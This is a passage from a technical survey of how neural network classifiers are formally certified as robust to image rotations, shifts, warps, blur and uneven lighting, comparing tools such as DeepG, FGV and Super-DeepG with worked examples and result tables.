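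Testing cannot cover a continuous range of parameters. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the attack fails at 30 and at 30.00009 degrees, it could still succeed at an angle in between. There are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, however, so a program can run the network on each one.

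### What independent intervals lose

When a black row of pixels with one white pixel is shifted to the right by s, where s lies between 0 and 1, the white pixel's value falls to 1 − s and its right-hand neighbour's rises to s. The shifted images therefore form the line segment used as the running example for comparing shapes. Linear functions of s describe this segment exactly, but the box around it also includes an image in which both pixels are black and one in which both are white.

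When an MNIST digit is rotated, all 784 pixel values depend on a single angle. They are nonlinear functions of that angle, so linear bounds are not exact, but the bounds still capture which pixels brighten together and which darken as others brighten.

Interval arithmetic also loses precision within a single pixel. Suppose the two neighbours that contribute to a pixel both have the value 0.8. Their weighted average is 0.8 for every shift. But if each weight can range over [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives a sum between 0 and 1.6, because it treats the weights as independent even though they add up to 1.

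### Bounding one operation at a time

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method for rotations with the DeepPoly verifier, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They ran the rotation program on an interval of angles instead of a single angle, which gave a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. To limit the loss just described, they also computed the range of the values being combined, which a weighted average cannot leave, and kept the overlap of the two ranges. In the example with two equal neighbours, this gives exactly 0.8. Their perturbation set was larger than a set of rotations because it also allowed small independent changes to the pixels before the rotation.

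The bounds were too loose for wide ranges of angles, so Singh and colleagues split the range twice. They divided it into n parts, divided each part into m smaller pieces, and computed a box of images for each piece. They then enclosed the m boxes from each part in one larger box and verified the network on that larger box. With n = 10 and m = 100, the program computes 1,000 boxes of images but analyses the network only ten times. The final boxes are tighter than those from a single calculation over each part, because calculating over smaller pieces better captures how the quantities in the rotation formula change together.

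Semantify-NN, the tool of Mohapatra and colleagues, adds the transformation to the network as extra layers. Some changes fit this form easily. Clipping a value z to the range from 0 to 1, for example, takes two ReLUs:

min(max(z, 0), 1) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

Changes of hue also need only one hidden layer of ReLUs, because the red, green and blue values are piecewise linear functions of hue. Mohapatra and colleagues report that Semantify-NN certified parameter ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same verifiers did with a box of pixel values as input. Splitting the parameter range increased the certified ranges by another 100 to 300 per cent.

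This approach works less well for rotation, because errors accumulate over its sines, cosines, absolute values and products. Balunović and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by comparing linear bounds built for each operation in the formula with bounds built for the formula as a whole. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the operation-by-operation bounds certified 14 per cent of images and the whole-formula bounds 90 per cent. For scaling by up to 4 per cent the figures were 23 and 75 per cent, and for shearing by up to 10 per cent they were 12 and 38 per cent. Plain intervals certified no images in any of these tests.

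### DeepG

DeepG, the system of Balunović and colleagues, treats a pixel's value as a single function p(κ) of the transformation's parameters κ, such as an angle or a pair of shifts. It looks for the linear lower bound w·κ + b with the smallest average distance from p(κ), and for an upper bound in the same way.

**Fit a line to samples.** DeepG picks parameters κ₁, …, κ_N at random and computes the pixel's value at each. It then minimises the average gap

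(1/N) Σᵢ [p(κᵢ) − (w·κᵢ + b)]

subject to w·κᵢ + b ≤ p(κᵢ) for every sample. The unknowns w and b appear only linearly, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The line lies below the curve at the samples but may rise above it elsewhere.

**Bound the worst violation.** The amount by which the line exceeds the curve is f(κ) = w·κ + b − p(κ). To bound f over a whole range, DeepG needs a limit on how fast it can change, which it obtains by applying interval arithmetic to the derivatives. For a box of parameters with centre c and side lengths hⱼ,

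f(κ) ≤ f(c) + ½ Σⱼ gⱼhⱼ,

where gⱼ is an upper limit on the size of the derivative in direction j. DeepG repeatedly divides the box with the highest bound, until no bound exceeds the largest value found so far by more than a tolerance ε. This procedure is called Lipschitz optimisation. The curve has kinks where the inverse map crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, but it never jumps, and Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, prove that limiting the derivatives wherever they exist is enough.

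DeepG lowers the line by the violation it found plus ε, which makes the line a valid lower bound for every parameter in the range, including those DeepG never sampled.

Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of an MNIST digit for angles φ between 0 and π/4, or 45 degrees. Their five samples are:

| φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

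The linear program returns 1.07 − 0.9φ, which passes through the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 and below the others. This line is not a valid lower bound, because it equals 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel is brighter than 1. With ε = 0.02, Lipschitz optimisation finds a violation of 0.08. DeepG therefore lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

The random samples affect only how tight the bound is. The bound is valid because of the limit on the derivatives, so the certificate is deterministic. Balunović and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the average gap comes, with high probability, within about ε of the smallest that any valid line can achieve.

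In practice, ε mattered more than the number of samples. In a test combining rotations of up to 2 degrees with scaling of up to 5 per cent, DeepG with 100 samples certified 54.8 per cent of images at ε = 0.1 and 96.5 per cent at ε = 0.01, taking 1.1 and 1.2 seconds respectively to compute the bounds. With 10,000 samples and an ε a thousand times smaller, the share rose only to 98.2 per cent, while the time rose to 46 seconds.

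### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues took 100 random test images from each dataset, discarded those that the network misclassified, and calculated their percentages from the rest. They passed the bounds to DeepPoly, which kept the parameters as shared variables, and repeated the test with interval bounds and the same splits. The last column gives the number of certified images out of all 100, as reported in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022). Dividing this count by the percentage gives the number of correctly classified images.

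| Dataset and changes | Correct, of 100 | Intervals, % of correct | DeepG, % of correct | DeepG, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 98 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 86 |
| MNIST: translation ±2 pixels each way | 100 | 0 | 77.0 | 77 |
| MNIST: scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 100 | 0 | 34.0 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 74 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 72 | 0 | 54.2 | 39 |
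| CIFAR-10: scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 79 | 0 | 54.4 | 43 |

Both results are given as 87.8, but one represents 86 images and the other 65. Their certified accuracies over all images differ by 21 percentage points.

Intervals did worst when several parameters varied at once. A simple attack that tried 100 random rotations per image caused no misclassifications among the 98 MNIST digits that were originally classified correctly, so the twelve that DeepG did not certify were neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

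DeepG also worked on larger networks if the rotation was small. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91.1 per cent of the correctly classified images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, compared with 1.3 per cent using intervals. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image on this network, and verification with DeepPoly took 528. On small networks with a fast verifier, the pixel bounds take longer than verification, and Yang and colleagues describe them as the main bottleneck.

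### Fast intervals and many splits

Splitting can compensate for loose bounds, because a curve is nearly constant over a small enough range. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) of Yang and colleagues uses only intervals, both for the pixels and inside the network, but computes them quickly enough to split a range of angles into thousands of parts.

FGV is fast because it reorganises the interpolation. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on its pixel values, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image in a batch. Typically, more than 99 per cent of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the rest. A graphics processor (GPU) then handles all pixels in parallel. For a batch of 256 MNIST images, the interval calculation from Semantify-NN took 33.1 seconds, while FGV took 0.25 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.0029 seconds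 on a GPU. Most of the roughly hundredfold speedup on the ordinary processor therefore came from the algorithm.

The intervals remain loose. In a worked example, Yang and colleagues scale a 3 × 3 image by up to 2 per cent. Its top left pixel is 0.55, and the neighbouring pixels are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. FGV bounds the pixel's new value between 0.53 and 0.57. No average of these four pixels can exceed 0.55, so the interval is about twice as wide as necessary.

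This did little harm on networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on such intervals. FGV certified 94.2 per cent of all 10,000 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, in 0.00045 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 63.2 per cent, in 0.465 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 test needed 100,000 parts of 0.0002 degrees each. Yang and colleagues also applied FGV to a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. When the photograph could rotate by up to 2 degrees, the certified range of steering angles was 5.4 degrees wide on average. With ordinary training, the range for the same network was 180 degrees, which covers every possible steering angle.

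In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) ran FGV on the networks from the DeepG experiments, which had no such training. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV certified 19 of 100 images with parts of 0.0002 degrees and 23 with parts ten times smaller. Another tenfold reduction raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image, but FGV certified no more images. In exact arithmetic, finer splitting should eventually certify every robust image, because the boxes shrink towards single images. The plateau therefore probably has a numerical cause, such as rounding.

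When a transformation has several parameters, the total number of parts is the product of the numbers for each parameter. Yang and colleagues divided each direction of a two-pixel MNIST translation into steps of 0.05 pixels, which gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 parts. A combination of shearing, rotation and scaling, each by up to 2 per cent or 2 degrees, needed 16 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 parts. Tighter bounds allow wider parts, so fewer are needed.

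### Several lines per pixel

Batten and colleagues tighten the bounds by using several lines at once. Their lower bound is the highest of q lines and their upper bound is the lowest of q lines:

maxⱼ (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) ≤ p(κ) ≤ minⱼ (w′ⱼ·κ + b′ⱼ).

The white dot from above shows what this gains. If the shift s ranges from −1 to 1, the pixel where the dot started has value 1 − |s|. A single line above this curve must be at least 1 at the peak, s = 0, and a single line below it can average at most 0. The area between them is therefore at least 2. Using the two upper lines 1 + s and 1 − s reduces the area to 1.

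Batten and colleagues first fit a single line, as DeepG does, and split the range at the point where the gap between the line and the samples is largest. They then fit one line to each part. Each line must still bound all the samples, including those in the other part, so that the enclosed region stays convex. Finally, they use Lipschitz optimisation to shift the lines until the bounds are valid everywhere.

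Convexity also limits how tight the bounds can become. For the white dot, even infinitely many lines would leave the whole triangle under the peak, because the triangle is the convex hull of the curve. Splitting the range at s = 0 and verifying each half separately would make the bounds exact, since the curve is a straight line on each side. But each half would need its own run of the verifier. Batten and colleagues preferred several lines and a single run because their verifier, based on mixed-integer linear programming, was precise but slow.

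They tested both kinds of bound on 50 random MNIST images, without splitting and with a limit of 30 minutes per image. On a convolutional network, replacing single lines with pairs of lines raised the share of images certified for rotation from 20 to 48 per cent, for shearing from 18 to 50, for scaling from 0 to 10 and for translation from 0 to 32. On a two-layer network, the gain was at most 6 percentage points. That network was so fragile that they could test only very small transformations, for which the curves are almost straight.

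The gain was also small when they split the range. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark with rotation and shearing, DeepG certified 54.2 per cent of the correctly classified images. Batten and colleagues reached 65 per cent with single lines and 66 per cent with pairs. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the more precise verifier and from giving it the valid range of each pixel.

### Super-DeepG

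Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, returns to one lower and one upper line per pixel. It computes them without iterative solvers, replacing both of DeepG's slow steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The new fitting step uses the fact that the best lower line touches at least one sample. If it touched none, moving it up slightly would reduce the average gap without breaking any constraint. Super-DeepG therefore finds the range of possible slopes for a line through each sample. The slope must be at most the smallest slope from that sample to any sample on its right, and at least the largest slope from it to any sample on its left. The average gap changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is at one end of this range.

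In DeepG's example, the slopes from the sample at φ = 0.1 to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line's slope must therefore be at most −0.9, and it has no lower limit because no samples lie to the left. This sample is to the left of the average angle, so a higher slope makes the gap smaller, and −0.9 is best. The resulting line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, as before. The sample at 0.7 gives the same line, and no valid line passes through the other three.

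For the correction, DeepG refines its search step by step, and each step depends on the last. Super-DeepG instead divides the range into N equal pieces from the start and evaluates the gap between curve and line at the centre of each. Suppose that the range has width h and the gap changes by at most L per unit of the parameter. Between a centre and the edge of its piece, the gap can then fall by at most Lh/(2N). Super-DeepG takes the smallest gap among the centres, subtracts this amount and shifts the line accordingly. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, it needs

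N ≥ Lh/(2ε).

For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues used L = 29 per radian. A range of one degree is about 0.017 radians, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires 247 pieces. Processing them all can take more computation than DeepG's search, but the GPU does it in one pass.

The amount of computation rises with the number of parameters, because d parameters give N^d pieces and each candidate in the fitting step passes through d + 1 samples instead of one. Few samples are enough, however. On MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues found no major improvement beyond ten samples.

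The next table lists results for the same MNIST network and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network classifies 98 of the 100 test images correctly.

| Method | Parts | Certified, of 100 | % of correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 24,000 | 70 | 71.4 | 2.81 |
| DeepG | 10 | 86 | 87.8 | 48.38 |
| Pairs of lines (Batten and colleagues) | 10 | 91 | 92.9 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 10 | 86 | 87.8 | 1.14 |
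| DeepG | 60 | 98 | 100 | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 98 | 100 | 0.40 |

With ten parts, pairs of lines certified five more images than single lines. With 60 parts, single lines certified every image that the network classifies correctly, including the twelve that DeepG left undecided in 2019. For a single parameter, finer splitting therefore helped more than a tighter shape. Super-DeepG also took less time with 60 parts than with ten, because the narrower parts needed fewer samples and far fewer pieces for the correction.

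Cohen and colleagues timed the methods on different machines, running FGV and Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG, which has no GPU version, on an older processor. They report that Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images, but DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6, a factor of about 315. Yang and colleagues had measured only 78 seconds for DeepG on the same benchmark. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG would be about ten times faster, and a version with ten samples, which took 1.9 seconds, would be about 40 times faster.

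Super-DeepG also certified slightly more images than DeepG in some tests, such as 75 versus 69 for CIFAR-10 scaling. The two methods produce nearly the same pixel bounds, so the difference may come from the network verifier, which was CROWN for Super-DeepG and DeepPoly for DeepG.

### Results on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, was too large for DeepG and the method of Batten and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues tested a network from the 2024 verification competition that had not been trained against geometric changes. It classified 59 of the first 100 images correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 each method certified. For FGV, it gives the best result over several part sizes.

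| Change | FGV | Seconds | Super-DeepG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 10 | about 10 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Scaling ±2% | 35 | 13 | 36 | 4.3 |
| Shearing ±2% | 47 | 9 | 48 | 3.2 |

Super-DeepG is clearly more precise only for rotation. FGV ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried smaller parts for rotation, so hardware partly limited its results there. Even for rotation, Super-DeepG certified fewer than a third of the correctly classified images.

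The two methods are closer on the networks that Yang and colleagues trained for FGV. For TinyImageNet rotations of up to 5 degrees, FGV certified 13.1 per cent of all test images in 0.79 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 13.0 per cent in 1.28 seconds each. On MNIST, FGV was 85 times faster at almost the same certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG was slightly faster because it needed only 1,600 parts, while FGV used 100,000.

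### What the proof assumes about interpolation

Each of these certificates covers the images that a particular interpolation formula produces. The early DeepPoly method weighted each neighbouring pixel by its straight-line distance from the sampled point, while DeepG and its successors use bilinear weights. A 10-degree rotation therefore gives slightly different images under the two rules, and a proof for one does not automatically cover the other. DeepG can handle other interpolation rules that limit how fast pixel values change. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, has no such limit because the values jump. But it produces only finitely many images, so a program could in principle test them all.

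The formula also has to assign values to areas that a rotation or shift brings in from outside the original image. DeepG and FGV make these areas black by default. FGV can instead repeat the border pixels by enlarging the image before the transformation and cropping it afterwards. Storing the transformed image with 256 brightness levels can change each pixel by up to a further 1/510, which the verifier can cover by widening its bounds by that amount.

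A camera that tilts records the scene afresh, including parts that were previously outside the frame, rather than applying one of these formulas to an existing photograph. This difference matters for the application Cohen and colleagues have in mind, which is detecting runways from an aircraft as it lands. A proof about resampled photographs is evidence about a tilted camera only to the extent that the formula reproduces what the camera would record.

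A point cloud represents an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. A rotation acts directly on these coordinates, so interpolation is unnecessary and the verifier only has to bound sines and cosines.

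## How are warps, blur and uneven lighting certified?

A rotation moves every pixel according to one angle. A distorting lens can move different parts of an image in different directions, so describing the distortion may take many more parameters. Blur and uneven lighting leave the pixels in place but change their values. Blur changes each value according to the neighbouring pixels, and uneven lighting changes it according to the pixel's position. Some of these changes are much harder to enclose than others, and the number of parameters matters less than how the pixel values depend on them.

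### Displacement fields

A displacement field gives each pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, u and v. The pixel then takes the image's bilinearly interpolated value at the displaced position. For an MNIST image, a field has 784 vectors, or 1,568 numbers.

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues developed the first certificates for such fields in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020). In their perturbation set, no pixel may move by more than δ, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in each coordinate. A uniform shift of the whole image satisfies γ = 0. Without the γ limit, neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, and even displacements one pixel long can make an image look ragged.

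The first step is to find the range of each pixel. Inside a square between four neighbouring pixel centres, bilinear interpolation has the form

A + Bu + Cv + Duv.

For a fixed u this is linear in v, so the value cannot have its only minimum or maximum in the interior. If u and v may each vary by up to δ, the pixel can move anywhere in a square, which the grid lines cut into rectangles. The value is linear along each edge of these rectangles, so its extremes lie at their corners. With δ = 0.5 there are nine corners to check. If δ instead limits the straight-line distance the pixel moves, the region is a disc, and finding the extremes along its edge requires finding the roots of a degree-four polynomial.

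For a greyscale image with no limit on γ, the resulting box is exactly the perturbation set. Each pixel moves independently and its value varies continuously with its displacement, so each combination of values in the box comes from some displacement field. In a colour image, a pixel's three colour values share one displacement, so the box also contains colours that no displacement produces.

### Smoothness constraints

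A limit on γ makes the box too large, because neighbours can no longer move independently. To use this limit, the verifier has to connect pixel values to displacements. Ruoss and colleagues therefore bound each pixel between two planes:

λ₀ + λ₁u + λ₂v ≤ pixel value ≤ μ₀ + μ₁u + μ₂v.

Linear programming fits the planes at the same corner points. Subtracting a plane from A + Bu + Cv + Duv leaves an expression of the same form, whose extremes also lie at the corners, so planes that are valid bounds at the corners are valid everywhere between them. DeepG has to correct its bounds after fitting them to samples, but these planes need no correction.

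The planes alone cannot improve on the exact pixel ranges, because each pixel has its own u and v. They help with rotations because all pixels share one angle. Here, they help only when combined with the smoothness constraints, which require −γ ≤ u₀ − u₁ ≤ γ for neighbouring pixels 0 and 1, and the same for v.

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbouring pixels whose original values are x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. The limits are δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, and the network's margin is

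max(0, 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25) + max(0, x₁ − x₀ − 0.125).

The first term is never negative and the second is at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125, so the margin is at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125. The exact pixel ranges are [0, 0.25] for x₀ and [0.25, 0.75] for x₁, which give a lower bound of −0.125 on the margin.

The planes that matter are x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25u₀ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5u₁. Substituting them gives

margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.5u₁ − 0.25u₀.

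If the displacements are independent, the worst case is u₁ = −0.5 and u₀ = 0.5, and the bound is still −0.125. With the smoothness constraint, u₀ can be at most −0.25 when u₁ is −0.5. The bound then rises to 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.0625, which proves robustness. (As a sum of two ReLUs, this margin obviously cannot be negative, but a bound of zero would still allow a tie between the classes.)

For a full network, the verifier adds the planes and constraints to a linear program and solves it whenever it needs to bound a linear function of the pixels. The constraints can also be used in the exact but slower MILP method.

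### Results for displacement fields

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random images from each dataset and limited MILP to five minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of images certified when each coordinate of a displacement may be up to 0.4 pixels.

| Network | Verifier | No limit on γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, trained on attacks | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
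| | MILP | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, large, certified training | DeepPoly | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| | MILP | 84 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, small, certified training | DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| | MILP | 38 | 46 | 67 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, medium, certified training | DeepPoly | 36 | 37 | 43 | 43 |
| | MILP | 42 | 51 | 57 | 58 |

The percentages are presumably measured over the correctly classified images. They cannot be certified accuracies over all test images, because the two CIFAR-10 networks classify only 42.6 and 43.6 per cent of the test set correctly. If only correctly classified images are counted, the 69 per cent for the small CIFAR-10 network corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 29 per cent.

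A proof for unrestricted fields also covers smooth ones, so the results in the first column, which use only the pixel ranges, hold for every value of γ. For the small MNIST network, adding the smoothness constraints with γ = 0.001 raised DeepPoly's result from 6 to 77 per cent. But this value of γ allows little more than uniform shifts, because the displacements at opposite corners of an MNIST image, which are 54 steps apart, can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each coordinate.

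The linear programs also slow verification. On the small CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly took 0.2 seconds per image without them and 94.7 seconds with them at γ = 0.1. On a residual network with 108,000 neurons, the same constraint raised MILP's result only from 87 to 89 per cent and increased the time per image from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

All the displacements tested were smaller than one pixel. MILP certified 5 per cent of images on a small MNIST network at δ = 0.9 with no limit on γ. A rotation is also a displacement field, but turning an MNIST image by 10 degrees moves its corner pixels by about 3.3 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations. They also suggest feeding their own pixel ranges into DeepG to certify a warp followed by a rotation.

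### Blur and other filters

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights come from a small table called the kernel, and applying the kernel at every position is called convolution. A 3 × 3 box blur gives all nine pixels the weight 1/9. Motion blur from a shaking camera spreads the weight along a line instead.

Convolution multiplies pixel values by kernel weights and adds the results. For a given image the pixel values are constants, so the output is linear in the weights. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use this to represent blur exactly. They draw a straight line from the identity kernel, which leaves the image unchanged, to a target kernel P:

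K(z) = (1 − z) · identity + z · P, with z between 0 and 1.

Convolving the image I with K(z) gives (1 − z)I + z(I ∗ P), where I ∗ P is the fully blurred image. The perturbation set is therefore the line segment between the original and the blurred image.

Take a row of three pixels with values (0.3, 0.9, 0) and black beyond its ends. The target kernel is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so K(z) = (z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3). The three altered pixels are

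0.3 + 0.1z, 0.9 − 0.5z and 0.3z.

At z = 1 the row is (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). Suppose a classifier's margin is x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.7. On the segment the margin equals 0.2 + 0.1z, so the classifier is robust. The smallest box around the segment also contains points with x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0, where the margin is −0.3.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's earlier method (2022) gives an even larger box. It lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood, so x₂ and x₃ could both be 0 and the margin could fall to −0.7. A proof for this box covers every averaging kernel of the given size, but such proofs are hard to find.

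Brückner and Lomuscio put one linear layer in front of the network. The layer's only input is z, its weights are the blurred image minus the original, and its biases are the original image. They used Venus, a verifier that can split the range of z. The table shows how many images they certified for the full range of z, from 0 to 1. The MNIST benchmark has 45 cases on three fully connected networks. The CIFAR-10 benchmark has 50 correctly classified images and a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters.

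| Target kernel | MNIST, 3 × 3 | MNIST, 5 × 5 | MNIST, 9 × 9 | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | CIFAR-10, 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 44 | 36 | 9 | 32 | 22 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 44 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 42 | 31 | 13 | 35 | 23 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 45 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 40 |

Venus found a counterexample in every remaining case and never reached the limit of 1,800 seconds. The numbers are therefore lower for large kernels because the networks fail on strong blur, not because the verifier is weak. For ranges of z up to 0.2, Brückner and Lomuscio certified at least 44 of the 50 CIFAR-10 images for each kernel. The slowest set of 50 took about five minutes per image. They also ran the older method with the same verifier on these benchmarks and two others, and it certified nothing, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

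The segment contains mixtures of a sharp and a blurred image, but real camera blur isn't always such a mixture. A mixture with a 9 × 9 motion blur gives equal weight to all the pixels along the line except the centre one, whereas a shorter camera movement would give no weight to the most distant pixels. A certificate for the longer blur therefore does not cover the shorter one, which needs its own proof or parameter. The method allows several parameters, each with a fixed table of coefficients, but the experiments used only one.

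### Uneven lighting

A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across an image, such as a shadow that deepens towards one side. The term comes from MRI, where imperfect equipment makes some parts of a scan brighter than others. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik et al., 2021) introduced VeriNetBF, a verifier for bias fields that could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs.

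Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, give the definition. Each pixel is multiplied by one polynomial in its position, and a second polynomial may then be added. For a row of n pixels and polynomials of degree k,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ · (a₀ + a₁(i/n) + … + aₖ(i/n)ᵏ) + b₀ + b₁(i/n) + … + bₖ(i/n)ᵏ.

With k = 0, this scales contrast by the factor a₀ and shifts brightness by b₀. For a two-dimensional image and k = 3, each polynomial has 16 coefficients, one for each term rⁱcʲ, where r and c are the row and column positions and i and j each range from 0 to 3.

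The polynomials may curve across the image, but the pixel values are linear in the coefficients, because the positions and the original values are fixed. In the three-pixel row, multiplying by a₀ + a₁(i/3) gives

0.3a₀ + 0.1a₁, 0.9a₀ + 0.6a₁ and 0.

Ranges for the coefficients therefore define a zonotope exactly, and a single linear layer can produce it. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a CIFAR-10 benchmark of this kind. Its networks had 45,000 nodes but only 16 inputs. These inputs were the coefficients, and their ranges formed an ordinary l-infinity ball.

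In their tests, Henriksen and Lomuscio used only the multiplying polynomial. Its constant term could vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients between −ε/15 and ε/15. Each pixel's brightness is therefore multiplied by a factor between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε.

Interval arithmetic loses the advantage of the exact input set at the added layer. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for a brightness change of up to λ as for the l-infinity ball of radius λ. A network trained on these bounds therefore has to withstand arbitrary noise of up to λ per pixel, even when the only intended change is brightness.

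They compared two forms of certified training. One uses intervals to bound the ReLUs inside the network, and the other carries linear functions of the 16 coefficients forward from layer to layer. The second needs more computation as the number of inputs grows. By their formula, one training step for a ten-class network with 16 inputs takes about as much computation as 45 ordinary runs, but it would take as much as 6,157 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The measured training time was only eight to nine times that of ordinary training.

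The table gives accuracy on unchanged images, then certified accuracy, both as percentages of the whole test set. The paper states ε as a whole number, apparently a percentage. The MRI scans show brain tumours in four classes.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Training with intervals | Training with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 82.9 / 41.2 | 72.1 / 71.3 | 81.0 / 78.5 |
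| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.9 / 5.7 | 66.8 / 64.9 | 79.6 / 75.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 46.3 / 35.2 | 76.6 / 62.9 |
| MRI | 10 | 97.8 / 17.4 | 97.2 / 92.1 | 97.9 / 96.1 |
| MRI | 40 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 87.4 / 44.3 | 97.4 / 96.6 |

Training with linear bounds improved both numbers in all these tests, and the gap widened as ε grew. For MRI and ε = 1, training with intervals did slightly better.

### Linear and non-linear parameters

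Bias fields and mixtures with a blurred image share one form:

x′ = g₀ + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ,

where the g's are fixed images and the z's are parameters with known ranges. A zonotope with m generators represents this set without error, however many pixels the image has. When the parameters move pixels, they determine where the program reads the image. The result generally contains products such as uv and changes its formula at every grid line, so a single convex shape has to include extra images.

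Whether a change is linear in its parameters depends on the choice of parameters as well as on the type of change. Gaussian blur, for example, is linear in the kernel weights, but those weights are nonlinear functions of the blur width σ. A verifier that starts from a range of σ therefore has to enclose a curve of kernels.

Combining two linear changes can also produce a product of their parameters. Changing the contrast of a partly blurred image by a factor α gives αI + αz(I ∗ P − I). If z runs from 0 to 1, a verifier can replace αz with a new variable t, where 0 ≤ t ≤ α. The image is then linear in α and t, so a star set can represent the perturbation set exactly. Strong lighting or sharpening may require clipping pixel values to [0, 1], which makes them piecewise linear in α and t and adds ReLUs in front of the network.

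Warps in one dimension are an intermediate case. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, a draft from September 2025, presents VeriS, a tool that verifies networks against filters and time-warps of sound and heart recordings. A time-warp shifts each sample along the recording by a fixed pattern of offsets multiplied by one parameter z. Interpolation between two samples is piecewise linear in z and involves no products, so ReLU layers can compute it exactly. But the verifier still has to approximate or split the added ReLUs, and there are many because VeriS computes an interpolation weight for every pair of positions in the recording. For spoken-command recognition, the original network and the added layers together have about 41,000 neurons with a filter and 48 million with a time-warp.

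With the verifier NeuralSAT, VeriS solved 94 per cent of 3,564 filter problems within 30 seconds each; it proved robustness in 72 per cent and found counterexamples in 21 per cent. It solved 49 per cent of 1,944 time-warp problems within 60 seconds each, all by proving robustness. For spoken commands, the number of proofs fell from 281 of 360 when z could reach 0.1 to 19 of 360 when it could reach 0.3. The filter and time-warp problems used partly different data and ranges of z, so the gap in solve rates does not measure the effect of the added ReLUs alone.

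Recent work still needs approximation to handle two-dimensional movement. A homography describes how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, and its formula divides by an expression that depends on the pixel's position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses Lipschitz optimisation, as DeepG does, to construct linear bounds on the transformed input.

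## How are word and character edits represented?

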